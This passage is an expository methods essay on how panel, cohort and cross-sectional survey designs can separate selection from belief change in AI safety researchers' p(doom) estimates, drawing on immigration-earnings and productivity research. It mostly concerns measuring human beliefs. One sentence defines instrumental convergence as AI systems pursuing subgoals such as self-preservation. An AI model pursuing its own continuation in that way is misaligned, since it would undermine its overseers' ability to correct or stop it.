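# Panel and cohort designs for separating selection from within-person change in AI risk estimates

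## Three sources of high risk estimates and the designs that tell them apart

People who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, put a much higher probability on catastrophe than most other AI researchers do. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe outcome, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who lead work on such risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, without naming a cause. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, well above the typical answer of published AI researchers.

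People who already worry about AI may be more likely to join the field, and the organisers warned that their respondents were self-selected. Members who worry less may be more likely to leave. Estimates may also rise after people join, as they read the field's arguments and work with colleagues who take the danger seriously. All three can happen at once, and a single survey cannot separate them. Economists met the same problem when they asked whether immigrants' wages catch up with those of native-born workers, since any census includes only immigrants who came and have not left. Much of the useful arithmetic comes from that literature and related fields.

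### Splitting the gap between members and outsiders

A baseline is a person's estimate recorded before joining the field. Entry selection is the difference at baseline between those who join and a comparison population, such as AI researchers who work on other things. Retention selection is the difference at baseline between the joiners who stay and all joiners. Excess change is the average change in the estimates of those who stay, minus the average change in the comparison population over the same years. The subtraction is needed because news about AI also changes the estimates of people outside the field.

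Employers, funders and conference hosts can select people, as can people's own decisions to join. One commenter on the Summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, then told them to read memos advocating those ideas before the survey. That would mix selection with within-person change in a single event. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they engaged with the memos.

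Let B stand for an average estimate at baseline and N for an average now. The subscript P marks the comparison population, E everyone who entered the field, and S the entrants who stayed. The gap today is N_S − N_P. Adding and subtracting the baselines leaves it unchanged:

N_S − N_P = (N_S − B_S) + (B_S − B_E) + (B_E − B_P) − (N_P − B_P)

Putting the two changes over time together gives the decomposition:

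N_S − N_P = (B_E − B_P) + (B_S − B_E) + [(N_S − B_S) − (N_P − B_P)]

The gap equals entry selection plus retention selection plus excess change. In an invented example, the comparison population's average rises from 5% to 8%. Entrants averaged 20% at baseline. Those who stayed averaged 24% at baseline and now average 30%. The gap today is 30 − 8 = 22 points. Entry selection accounts for 20 − 5 = 15 of them, retention selection for 24 − 20 = 4, and excess change for (30 − 24) − (8 − 5) = 3. A researcher who left out the comparison population would attribute all 6 points of the stayers' increase to being in the field, although people outside it rose by 3 points over the same period.

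Retention selection equals the share of entrants who left, multiplied by the baseline difference between stayers and leavers. If a third of the invented entrants left, the leavers must have averaged 12% at baseline. The stayers averaged 24%, and a third of that 12-point difference gives the 4 points of retention selection. Retention selection will be small in a field that loses few people, even if its leavers are quite unlike its stayers.

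The decomposition is an identity for means but not for medians. Surveys of p(doom) often report medians first, and the two can differ widely (the mean in the Summit survey was 34%). The split also depends on the scale. In the invented example, the stayers' odds of catastrophe go from 24:76 to 30:70, a factor of about 1.36, while the outsiders' odds go from 5:95 to 8:92, a factor of about 1.65. The outsiders therefore moved more on the odds scale, and excess change becomes negative. Arithmetic can't determine which scale is right, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the data.

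We can't determine from these quantities whether 30% is a good estimate. If the evidence of danger is strong, people who study it early will worry early and join, which produces entry selection. People who keep studying it at work may become even more worried, which produces excess change. Weak evidence combined with social pressure could produce the same figures. An average may be accurate even if it results entirely from selection, or the outsiders' 8% could be the accurate one.

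### When the field's own average moves

The field's average risk estimate can shift a good deal between two surveys without any individual changing their mind, because people with different views enter and leave the field. Demographers call this general process cohort replacement. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace the argument to the demographer Norman Ryder in 1965. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh later developed ways to measure how much of a trend is due to replacement.

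The exact form needed here appears in a study of firms. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, wanted to know how much of an industry's productivity growth came from surviving firms and how much from firms opening and closing. Put members in place of firms, and let stayers now mean everyone who was in the field at both dates. At the earlier date the field's average equals the stayers' average plus the leavers' share times their difference from the stayers. At the later date it equals the stayers' average plus the newcomers' share times their difference from the stayers. Subtracting one from the other gives:

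change in the field's average = stayers' change + newcomer share × (newcomers − stayers, at the later date) − leaver share × (leavers − stayers, at the earlier date)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the field's average estimate starts at 20%. The two-thirds who will stay average 24%, and the one-third who will leave average 12%. Later the stayers average 30% and newcomers, by then a quarter of the field, average 22%, which brings the field's average to 28%. Of the 8-point rise, 6 points come from the stayers' own change and 4 from the departures, while the newcomers lower the average by 2.

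It is easy to use the wrong dates in the formula. Older methods in the productivity literature compare newcomers, leavers and survivors with one common reference level, and Melitz and Polanec show that this overstates the contribution of entry whenever everyone's productivity is rising. In our example, the newcomers lowered the field's average by two points, but comparing their 22% with the old average of 20% makes them seem to have raised it by half a point. In Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity grew by 40 to 50% between 1995 and 2000, such errors in measuring entry and exit amounted to up to 10 percentage points of growth.

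This second identity includes no researchers outside the field, so it can explain why the field has become more or less worried, but not why the field is more worried than other researchers.

### What each design can identify

A cross-section is a survey of a group at one time. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask the group the same questions again later, without following the same people. In a cohort comparison, they sort the respondents of repeated surveys by year of entry and track each cohort's average. In a panel, they question the same people at two or more times, called waves, and link each person's answers.

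| Design | Entry selection | Retention selection | Excess change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section of members and outsiders | No, only the total gap | No | No |
| Repeated cross-section of both | No, only how the gap moves | No | No |
| Cohort comparison, first survey before entry, with outsiders | Yes | Only added to excess change | Only added to retention selection |
| Panel of people already in the field, with outsiders | No | Only for exits after the first wave, without a true baseline | Only from the first wave on |
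| Panel from baseline, with outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a cross-section, AI safety veterans could give higher risk estimates than newcomers because time in the field raises p(doom), or simply because only very worried people joined in the early years. Census data on wages show how much this kind of comparison can exaggerate change over time. In the 1990 figures of Borjas (1994), in *Assimilation and Changes in Cohort Quality Revisited*, immigrant men who had arrived in 1985–89 earned about 38% less than natives, and those who had arrived in 1965–69 earned about 1% more. This suggests that immigrants gain 39 points on natives in twenty years. But the 1965–69 arrivals had started only 18% behind, so they actually gained 19 points. Adjusting for age lowers the two figures to about 32 and 16, so the cross-section still doubles the gain. Most of the exaggeration arose because later cohorts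 started further behind. Borjas (1984), in *Assimilation, Changes in Cohort Quality, and the Earnings of Immigrants*, had already found the same pattern in the 1970 and 1980 censuses for most immigrant groups.

Tracking entry cohorts removes that error but not the effect of departures. Dustmann and Görlach (2015), in *Selective Out-Migration and the Estimation of Immigrants' Earnings Profiles*, distinguish the growth in mean earnings among those who remain from the growth that would have occurred had nobody left. The two are equal if everyone stays or if leaving is unrelated to earnings. Otherwise, repeated cross-sections measure only the first. In the invented example, comparing a cohort with outsiders yields 15 points of entry selection and a separate total of 7 points, but it cannot show that 4 of those 7 came from departures.

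How well a panel solves this depends largely on whom it starts with. Economists have often linked immigrants in a recent survey to their old earnings records. Crown and Akee (2026) point out in *Immigrant Earnings Assimilation, 1981–2021* that this gives a full history for people who stayed until the survey and none for those who left earlier. The equivalent here would be to find old estimates for today's AI safety researchers. With the invented figures, someone who did this would find a baseline of 24%, mistake it for the baseline of all entrants, and report entry selection of 19 points instead of 15.

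Researchers also cannot assume the direction of exit selection. The working paper behind those slides, *Immigrant Earnings Assimilation, 1981–2021* (Akee, Chin and Crown, 2026), used Social Security records to follow arrivals from their first year and found that immigrants who later left the United States had earned less than those who stayed. *Immigrant Earnings Assimilation in the United States* (Rho and Sanders, 2021), which also compared panel and cross-sectional estimates within one source, found that higher earners left. The size of the distortion also varies. Crown and Akee found that men who stayed reached earnings parity with native-born workers 8 years after arrival, compared with 11 years when stayers were pooled with eventual leavers, as they would be in a cross-section. The working paper treats this difference as small in practice, probably because leavers were a minority of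 each cohort. It also explains that if later cohorts start with lower earnings and low earners leave, both effects make a cross-section overstate earnings growth. If later cohorts start higher while low earners leave, the effects oppose each other and the net error could go either way. Studies of p(doom) likewise need to count who quit and record what they believed at the start, rather than rely on an intuition that less worried people quit.

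### Years in the field, calendar year and year of entry

Sorting members by entry year does not separate three possible influences on their risk estimates. Time in the field may raise estimates, events in a given year may shift everyone's estimates, and people who entered in 2015 may differ from people who entered in 2023. Years in the field always equal the current year minus the entry year, so none of the three can vary while the other two stay fixed, however large the sample. Sociologists call this the age-period-cohort problem, with age in place of years in the field.

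Two invented histories show how different causes can produce the same estimates. In the first, each year in the field adds one point to a member's estimate, and nothing else affects it. In the second, time in the field has no effect, but news adds one point a year to everyone's estimate, and each entry cohort is by disposition one point less worried than the cohort before it. In both histories, someone who entered in 2020 and answers in 2024 gives an estimate four points higher than someone who has just entered. The estimates also match for every other combination of entry year and survey year, so researchers could not distinguish the two histories by surveying members.

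One can add any number to the yearly slope for time in the field, add the same number to the slope for entry year, and subtract it from the slope for calendar year without changing any predicted answer. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) sets out the algebra. Only the straight-line parts of the three effects cancel in this way. Departures from a straight line can still be separated, so one can identify a jump in a particular year or a burst of change in a member's first months, but not the source of a steady drift.

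As Fosse and Winship stress, panels do not solve the problem of separating age, period and cohort effects, which here are the effects of time in the field, calendar year and entry year. A cross-section of members with different lengths of service measures the slope for time in the field minus the slope for entry year. A panel that follows a single cohort measures the slope for time in the field plus the slope for calendar year. Isolating the slope for time in the field requires a further assumption. Researchers can use the comparison population and assume that events change members' and outsiders' risk estimates by the same amount.

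That assumption can fail. Borjas had to make a similar assumption about wages, that conditions in a given period affect immigrants and natives by the same relative amount, but he doubted that this held in the 1980s. The pay gap between more and less educated workers widened in that decade. Immigrants had less schooling on average, so their wages would have fallen relative to natives' even if their skills had stayed the same. Similarly, a new AI model might change safety researchers' p(doom) more than outsiders' because researchers follow such releases closely, or less because they had expected it. In both cases, the difference would be counted as excess change.

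Weaker assumptions can still narrow the possible effects. Fosse and Winship recommend limiting the sign or size of one effect and calculating the range that remains for the others. For example, a researcher who assumes that events over some period did not lower estimates can treat the rise within one cohort as an upper limit on the effect of time in the field. Fosse and Winship also warn that age, period and cohort stand in for unmeasured causes. "Years in the field" covers colleagues, reading, new evidence and a salary that depends on the problem being real, and each would need to be measured separately.

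### Estimates already rising at entry

Even a panel that starts at baseline and has a well-chosen comparison population does not show how joining affects people's estimates, because many people change careers while their views are already changing. Suppose an applicant's estimate was 10% two years before entry, 15% one year before and 20% on joining, and would have reached 25% a year later in any job. If outsiders' estimates stayed flat, the panel would record five percentage points of excess change, none of it caused by the field. The panel can also hide a real effect of membership. If someone applies just after a frightening essay has temporarily raised her estimate, it may fall back afterwards and offset an increase caused by joining.

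The immigration literature helps little with this because most of it, as Dustmann and Görlach note, deals with selection on the level of earnings, not their growth. The closest evidence comes from Akee and colleagues, who studied immigrants who later left the United States. Those who had arrived in 2008–2010 saw their earnings fall in the last few years before they left, especially the women, while earnings stayed roughly flat until departure for those who had arrived in 1981–1983. They suspect that the Great Recession drove some of the departures in the 2008–2010 group.

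If people leave AI safety in the same way, because their worry is fading, the estimate of excess change could be far off. In the invented example, a third of the entrants started at an average of 12% and later left. Suppose their average had fallen to 9% by the time the stayers' average reached 30%. The stayers would have risen by 6 points and the leavers fallen by 3, so entrants as a whole would have risen by 3, the same as the outsiders. The stayers' 3 points of excess change would then come entirely from who remained. A measure of retention selection based on baselines would miss this, and a researcher could discover it only by continuing to survey people after they left.

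To account for selection at entry, a study needs at least two estimates from each person before they join, because a single baseline shows the level of their estimates but not the slope. People who join should then be compared with people whose estimates were rising at the same rate but who did not join.

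## One-off and repeated surveys that cannot follow individuals

### Leaders at the Summit on Existential Security

The 59 Summit attendees who agreed to publication gave estimates between 5% and 95%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The median answer among published AI researchers to a similar question is 5%, the same as the lowest estimate from these attendees.

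The survey is a cross-section, so it cannot show how the field came to be this worried. Repeating it with 59 different people at the next Summit would measure change only roughly. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the difference between the two means would have a margin of error of almost 9 points either way. Asking the same 59 people again would probably shrink that margin, because their stable differences in outlook would cancel out.

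Summit attendees were selected by invitation, in addition to having joined the field and stayed in it. The commenter who objected to the guest list guessed that it represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organiser agreed that the guests shared certain views, which seemed fair for an event on existential risk, but thought the commenter overestimated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and many attendees would have thought about the questions long before. Another commenter replied that several groups worry about existential risk without sharing those views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the five groups this commenter listed were decently represented.

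Some of the missing people are among the most pessimistic in the field, so a broader guest list might not have lowered the average. But the attendees' average is not quite N_S, the current average of everyone who has stayed in the field, so the gap between attendees and outside researchers also includes the unknown difference between attendees and others in the field.

### Bensinger's 2021 survey of safety and strategy researchers

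In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people. They worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. They gave a median probability of 20% (mean about 30%) that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. They gave a median of 30% (mean about 40%) that the same loss will occur because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

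These numbers resemble those from the 2026 Summit, but members' views may still have changed. Suppose the field's average was 34% in both years, nobody left, and newcomers averaging 28% came to make up half of the field. The original members' average must then have risen from 34% to 40%. The questions and the invited groups also differed, so it is uncertain whether the field's average stayed the same.

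Bensinger faced a similar problem with his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 eligible respondents (58%) did. He suspected that the field had shifted, but conceded that his original figure might have been wrong. If the field had shifted, less worried people may have joined or existing members may have become less worried.

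Answers differed more between employers than between years. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, MIRI respondents averaged 80% and OpenAI respondents about 21%, although only five respondents gave MIRI as their employer. MIRI may hire people who are already very worried, or its staff may persuade one another. Another survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents from a wider set of organisations, had a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question covered more kinds of catastrophe than Bensinger's, which should have made the answers higher. MIRI staff made up a larger share of Bensinger's sample, but the respondents in that sample who named another employer still averaged 28%. Someone who treated the two surveys as successive waves could mistake a difference in who was invited for a large change in the field's views.

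### AI researchers outside the field

The usual figure for outsiders comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Grace said the 2024 results were coming soon, but they still appear to be unpublished.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round of a survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The researchers collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses (15%). For the 2022 round, they had written to a random half of the previous year's authors at two of those venues, the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and received 738 responses (17%). The 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences held much the same views as the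 full sample, so inviting people from more venues probably did not change the results much.

Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Several versions of a more direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment produced medians of 5% or 10%. Means were higher and varied more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the version of the direct 2023 question that it adapted. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 was 9%.

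Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers have taken the survey before, but they don't report linking anyone's answers across rounds. They sent invitations to individual email addresses, so they may be able to match some respondents, though perhaps not many, if they kept the necessary records. If half of the 738 respondents from 2022 were eligible again in 2023, and 15% of those replied, about 55 people would have answered twice. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents and nearly all of the 2023 respondents answered the five-outcome question, so perhaps 40 people would have answered it both times. Even this group could provide a direct but rough estimate of how views changed among people outside AI safety. It would contain few AI safety researchers and could not show how joining the field affects anyone's views.

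### The people who did not respond

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results, and one reader objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk. Those researchers may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

Grace replied to objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few recipients could have based their decision to respond on their views about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. The median would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried. AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human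 machines. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought.

The last of these arguments is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about AI risk are unlikely to take a survey to express their fears about it. The argument about dropouts covers only people who started the survey, and most of those invited never started. Grace makes a good case that the median is not an artefact of who responded. The case is weaker for the mean and for the share of very high estimates. A tenth of the sample is too small to move the median far, but it could account for a good part of those who give 50% or more.

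Grace and colleagues also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but the median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and gave a higher median, 10% against 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate. The researchers could also check for bias using a 2023 pilot, in which they offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. If that group was also less worried, this would suggest that the survey misses unconcerned people when it doesn't pay them.

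### The rise from 3% to 9%

Grace (2023) plotted the individual answers from 2016 and 2022 side by side. The share of respondents who put at least 50% on extremely bad outcomes rose from 3% to 9%. One reader concluded that AI researchers were becoming more pessimistic, which may be true of the profession as a whole even if no individual researcher became more pessimistic.

Respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so perhaps half of those who answered in 2022 had not yet started in 2016. Suppose exactly half were new and none of the rest had changed their minds. The share giving estimates of 50% or more would still rise from 3% to 9% if 15% of the newcomers gave such estimates. If newcomers instead held the same views as everyone else, a net six researchers in every hundred must have moved from below 50% to 50% or more.

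A change in who responds could also raise the share. If 3% of all invited researchers held such views in 2022, just as in 2016, they would make up 9% of respondents if about half of them replied and only 16% of everyone else did. That would match the overall response rate of 17%. A gap in response rates this large seems unlikely with such a vague invitation, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. The median stayed at 5%, so the change was concentrated among high estimates, where a few dozen people make a visible difference, since 9% of the 559 people who answered the question in 2022 is about 50. The trend may not have lasted, since the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% in the next round.

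### Thought, familiarity and concern

In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, while those who had thought little or very little about them gave 5%. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may also think about it a lot because they are already concerned.

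They also report a much larger difference, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. If 71% of a group give more than 10%, its median must be above 10%. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found the same pattern in a smaller survey that measured knowledge instead of thought. The respondents were 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated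 (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety stems from unfamiliarity with the research.

Equally, people who take the danger seriously may go on to read about it and learn the vocabulary. The correlation is also weak, as familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Some of it may come from the roughly ten AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were far more concerned than the others. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field did the research, so they may not be typical of AI safety researchers. Field did not ask for probabilities, so these answers cannot be converted into p(doom).

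Field's survey included a small test of within-person change. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that a first encounter with the arguments transforms people's views. It provides little evidence about the effect of years of reading and conversation with colleagues. Only 87 participants reached the final part.

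If familiarity with AI in general raised estimates, long-serving AI researchers should be more worried than newer ones. In the 2023 survey, they were slightly less worried than respondents overall. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48% of those with twenty or more. Researchers may become less worried with experience, or earlier cohorts may always have been less worried. Some who became worried may also have moved into AI safety and stopped publishing at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents, which would lower the average estimate outside AI safety and raise it within the field.

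### The terms that stay empty

The decomposition uses means, so the natural comparison is between the Summit's 34% and the researchers' 16%, which gives a current gap of about 18 points. Using the researchers' 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes instead would make the gap 25 points. Neither comparison is exact, because the Summit organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and did so more than two years later. The outsiders' sample also includes some AI safety researchers. If they made up a tenth of it and averaged 34%, the other researchers would average about 14%, and the gap would grow by 2 points.

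| Quantity | Closest available figure |
|---|---|
| N_S, members who stayed, now | 34%, from 59 Summit attendees in 2026 |
| N_P, outsiders, now | 16%, from published AI researchers in 2023 |
| B_P, outsiders when members joined | Rough figures for people who joined around 2016, 2022 or 2023 |
| B_E, all entrants at baseline | None |
| B_S, entrants who stayed, at baseline | None |

Entry selection, retention selection and excess change each depend on at least one of the two missing baselines. Suppose, for simplicity, that the outsiders' average has always been 16% and that nobody has left the field. The whole gap is entry selection if members already averaged 34% when they joined, and excess change if they averaged 16%. They could also have averaged 40% and become less worried since, which would mean 24 points of entry selection and an excess change of −6 points.

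## How wording, time horizon and definitions change the number

A panel that recorded people's estimates before they joined AI safety could supply the missing baselines. But the difference between someone's two answers measures a change of mind only if she understood the question and used numbers the same way both times. A comparison group corrects for differences in interpretation only if outsiders' answers shift for the same reasons and by the same amount. People who join a field pick up its definitions and its way of using probabilities, while outsiders don't, so a researcher could easily mistake the resulting shift in answers for a change of mind beyond the comparison group's.

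### A percentage or one chance in X

An extreme case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) debate existential risks in 2022. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

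The researchers then resurveyed the same sample, first showing respondents ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. According to the tournament's 2023 report, respondents then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X. The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. A panel that switched formats between waves could record a 750,000-fold fall in estimated extinction risk even if no one had learned anything about extinction.

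The lower numbers are not necessarily more sincere. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a further test in which researchers removed the smallest of the example probabilities, and several respondents chose the smallest one left. They may have been badly calibrated, or may have meant only that the risk was very low. The experiment also changed the format and added the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to percentages or odds, each with or without the examples.

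Grace doubts that this effect explains the 5% median among AI researchers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She would also expect people who have thought hard about AI to have encountered other tiny probabilities and lowered their estimates, but their estimates are similar to other people's or slightly higher. To her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once.

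The rounding argument doesn't explain the public survey results well. Half of that sample gave 5% or more at first, and half later gave 1 in 15 million or less. Unless those two halves hardly overlapped, many people went from at least 5% to almost nothing. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may give steadier answers, but Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the example probabilities on experts or superforecasters.

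### Which catastrophe, and by when

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent in its 2023 survey one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
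| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not exceed the first, yet its median is twice as high. The shares in the last column, which Grace and colleagues also report, suggest why. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and when about half the sample gives at least 10%, a few respondents can move the median from one to the other. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance. The 100-year limit made a larger difference, 47% against 41%, but left the median unchanged, so someone who tracked only the medians would miss it and see only the smaller difference.

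Wording had much larger effects on the same researchers' forecasts of when AI would arrive. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability of a milestone by a given year and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports differences between the two formats on every prediction question, although a consistent forecaster would base both answers on the same beliefs. In 2023, respondents given fixed years expected machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task in 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities expected this in 17 years. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues could still detect the shift because they had used both formats in both years. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the previous year's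 combined forecast of 37 years.

Changing the deadline and the outcome can greatly reduce a disagreement about AI risk. In a later project, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years and added outcomes such as the loss of half the human population, the worried group's answer was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. If a researcher asked newcomers the first question and veterans the second, the effect of the different questions could be mistaken for an effect of experience.

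Even if the deadline in a question stays the same, the period it covers gets shorter with each wave of a long panel. Suppose someone in 2026 puts the chance of catastrophe before 2100 at 25% and thinks the yearly risk is constant. In 2036, if no catastrophe has happened, she should answer 22%, because ten of the 74 years have passed. If she still answers 25%, she has become more worried about the years that remain. Asking about "the next 100 years" keeps the period the same length, but then each wave covers different years.

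The meaning of the outcome can also vary. Several attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security explained how they had interpreted "permanent human disempowerment" in the organisers' question. One did not count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. The AI Impacts questions have the same difficulty, since some respondents wrote in catastrophes other than extinction.

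A shift in definition could produce excess change even if nobody's expectations have changed. Suppose an applicant expects an 8% chance of extinction and a further 12% chance that AI systems peacefully take over most decisions. Before joining, she counts only extinction and answers 8%. A year later, she has adopted her colleagues' broader definition and answers 20%. A panel would record a rise of 12 points, and comparing her with outsiders would not remove it.

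Answer options can have similar effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the first AI Impacts question but added the word "unimpeded" and had people choose between ranges such as 40–60%. It lists both changes among the likely reasons its audience gave much higher estimates than AI researchers had. A panel using these ranges would miss a change from 42% to 58% but record one from 59% to 61%.

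### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result from LEAP, a panel of AI experts that it surveys repeatedly. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast for "rapid" was 23% of panellists. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

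The blogger titotal, who helped persuade the institute to make the correction, used an example to show how far apart such numbers can be, even when they come from one belief about AI. In a slightly adapted version, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average vote she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is also her best answer if forecasts are scored by squared error, as the institute's were. If they were scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the vote share in the more likely case.

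Some panellists probably answered a question about AI progress instead of the one about votes. At least one, a superforecaster, said he had. If such people read the question correctly in a later wave, their answers could change even though their expectations had not.

The institute's team defended asking about votes because it can score those forecasts in 2030, when experts may still disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted both points but wanted the institute to also ask directly for the probability of rapid progress. Studies of p(doom) need that direct question even more, because someone who joined a group of worried people would tend to predict more worry among her colleagues, whether or not her own view changed.

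### Noise in individual answers

People often give different numbers to an identical question, because they round differently, misread it or are in another mood. Write each answer as Y = T + e, where T is the person's actual view at the time and e is the error. The observed change between two waves is then (T₂ − T₁) + (e₂ − e₁). If the errors are independent of each other and of the true views, and equally variable in both waves, then

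variance of observed change = variance of true change + 2 × error variance

Noise in people's answers can account for much of the change a panel records. This can be shown in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, which turn 50% into 0 and 20% into about −1.39. Suppose that individual changes over a year have a standard deviation of 0.7, or a variance of 0.49. The researchers also ask some members the same question twice within two weeks, too short a time for views to move much, and find changes with a standard deviation of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. Each change includes the errors in two answers, so the error in one answer has a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. An error of that size turns a true 20% into roughly 15% or 26%. The variance of true change over the year is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24, so about half of the variance in observed changes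 is noise.

Errors like these cancel out in an average, provided they are as likely to raise answers as to lower them. They still make the average less precise, so in this example the researchers would need about twice as many people to match the precision they would get with perfect answers. A changed understanding of "disempowerment" doesn't cancel out, because it pushes many people's answers in the same direction. The formula also fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it, because the errors are then positively correlated. In that case, a quick retest makes the question look more reliable than it is.

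Noise biases the results when researchers select people for extreme first answers. Some of those people really hold extreme views, while others happened to answer unusually high or low that day and will tend to give more moderate answers next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose first answers in the invented panel average −2.2 in log-odds, or about 10%, with a standard deviation of 1. The error variance of 0.125 is then an eighth of the total, so if views and errors follow bell curves, answers will on average move an eighth of the way towards the mean. Even if nobody changed their mind, those who first answered 50% would average about 43% at the next wave, and those who first answered 1% would average about 1.3%.

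If a fellowship admitted only the applicants with the highest estimates, its fellows would appear to become less worried after joining. A comparison group chosen for its low estimates would appear to become more worried, which would lower the excess change further. Researchers can avoid most of this distortion by measuring everyone twice before entry, then using the first answer to select people and the second as the baseline for change.

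### Percentage points and log-odds

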